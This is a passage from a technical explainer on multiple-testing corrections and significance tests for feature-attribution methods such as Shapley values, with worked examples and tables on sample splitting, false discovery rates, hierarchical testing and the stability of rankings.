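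### What sample splitting costs

Sample splitting works with any valid test and any method of choosing groups, including having a person look at heat maps, but each step uses less data. Suppose one of the 20 groups has a real effect with an expected t-statistic of 3.5 in the full sample, and the other 19 have none. The table shows how often each approach detects the real effect at the 5% level if the groups' averages are independent and normally distributed.

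| Approach | Detects the real effect |
|---|---|
| Test only this group, chosen in advance | 94% |
| Test all 20 groups with a Bonferroni correction | 68% |
| Select the largest and apply selective inference | 63% |
| Select the largest on one half and test it on the other | 43% |

Splitting does worst here because the first half identifies the right group only 62% of the time, and the second half then confirms it only 70% of the time. If the analyst can list all the groups in advance, it is better to correct for the number of groups. Splitting is more useful for groups that the analyst discovers, because the number of possible groups is very large or unknown. Shida and colleagues did not compare their method with splitting, so it is unknown which works better for Shapley scores.

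Related observations must stay in the same half when the data are split. If a firm has bonds in both halves, the second half is not independent of the first.

### Two ways to limit false positives

An analyst who tests many groups must choose which kind of error to limit. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection. The Bonferroni correction limits it whether or not the tests are independent. The betting tests for concepts instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false.

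The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.05 divided by the number of tests, then rejects the i null hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Suppose four of 20 groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so it rejects one null hypothesis. Benjamini-Hochberg rejects four, because 0.009 is below 4 × 0.05/20 = 0.01.

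The standard proof for this procedure covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Group totals can be negatively correlated because they add up to the prediction, so more credit for one group can mean less for another. A stricter version works under any dependence, but for 20 groups it divides every threshold by 3.6 and would reject nothing in this example.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limited the false discovery rate with knockoffs, artificial copies of features that have the same correlations as the originals but carry no additional information about the label. A feature counts as a discovery if it is more useful than its copy by a large enough margin. The number of copies that beat their originals by the same margin indicates how many discoveries are false. The method tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small language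 model and selected 129 as relevant to the sentiment of film reviews, with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

The guarantee requires copies from the features' true distribution, but Enkhbayar used a normal approximation. That approximation is doubtful for sparse features, which are exactly zero on many inputs. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but some may have effects too weak to detect. The 10% target is an average over repeated studies, so the share of false discoveries among these 129 could be higher.

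*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) applies the same error rate to sets of features in a single prediction. It gives two procedures, and the one with a proof requires a lot of computation.

### Testing down a hierarchy

With nested groups, the analyst can test broad concepts first, then test subgroups only within the significant ones. If the analyst fixes a single chain in advance, such as stripes, then the flank, then one patch, and stops at the first nonsignificant result, each test can use the full 5% threshold. Any false positive requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the chain, which happens at most 5% of the time. A tree with several branches needs a correction for multiple testing.

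Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, tested each group by changing all its features together and checking whether the model's loss tended to increase. If a group passed, they applied Benjamini-Hochberg to its immediate subgroups. In a model of eye disease caused by a herpes virus, 242 of 1,093 groups and single features had p-values below 0.05, and 107 remained significant under this procedure. Of these, 40 contained no smaller group or single feature that also passed. Six of the 40 were groups, for which the test could locate an effect in a region of the viral genome but not in any single feature. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) uses a similar procedure for models of data over time.

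In simulations with 500 features, the false discovery rate was 1.9% to 3.6%, against a target of 5%. Power rose from 72% with 32 inputs to 98% with 16,384. Lee and colleagues counted a broad group as a correct discovery if it contained any important feature. Nearly all groups near the top of the tree did. These easy discoveries lower the overall false discovery rate, so the rate could be higher among the smallest reported groups.

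The method assumes that a group containing an important feature is also important. This assumption can fail for signed mean credits, because opposite credits within a group can cancel. An analyst who finds a total of zero for stripes will probably never test the flank or the leg separately. Measuring importance by the best achievable accuracy avoids this problem, because adding features cannot make the best predictor worse.

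### Does a ranking survive more computing?

Software usually estimates Shapley values from random coalitions, so running it twice can produce different rankings for the same input. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top ranks are correct despite this randomness. The null hypothesis for the first rank is that the feature with the highest estimated Shapley value does not have the highest true value.

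The test uses a truncated normal distribution to account for the fact that the same estimates are used to choose the top feature and to test it. This usually amounts to comparing the top feature with the runner-up. At the 5% level, the difference between their two estimates must exceed 1.96 times its standard error, however many other features there are. If the top feature passes, the analyst tests the second against all the features ranked below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails.

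Goldwasser and Hooker took 30 inputs from each of five datasets and explained each input 50 times. The error rate never exceeded the chosen level for any input. But on data about German credit applicants, the test could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level.

An analyst can keep sampling until the ranking passes, but each new test adds a chance of error. StableSHAP, one of the paper's two algorithms for doing this, discards the estimates for an unresolved pair and draws a new, usually larger sample, so the rounds are independent. If two values are almost equal and the level is 10%, each round still has about a 5% chance of confirming the wrong order, and the total over five such rounds is about 20%. In the experiments, no error rate exceeded the chosen level, probably because the larger samples resolved most close comparisons. The other algorithm,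 SPRT-SHAP, uses a test designed for repeated checking and is more conservative.

For one input and a fixed network, this computational error is the only error, and it shrinks towards zero as the software samples more coalitions. If there are few enough groups to evaluate every coalition, the analyst does not need such a test unless the software also samples background inputs.

An average over many inputs has a second source of error. If n is the number of inputs and K the number of random coalitions per input, the variance of the average credit is

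τ²/n + σ²/(nK),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true credits across inputs and σ is the standard deviation of the noise from one random coalition. More computing on the same inputs increases K, which affects only the second term. The table uses τ = 1 and σ = 2.

| Inputs | Coalitions per input | Total coalitions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.144 |
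| 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.141 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.053 |

With 50 inputs, the standard error cannot fall below 0.141, however long the software runs. A ranking of average credits can therefore be identical in every run on the same 50 inputs and still change when the analyst collects 50 new ones. Spreading 5,000 coalitions over 500 inputs instead of 50 reduces the standard error by almost two thirds and takes about the same amount of computation.
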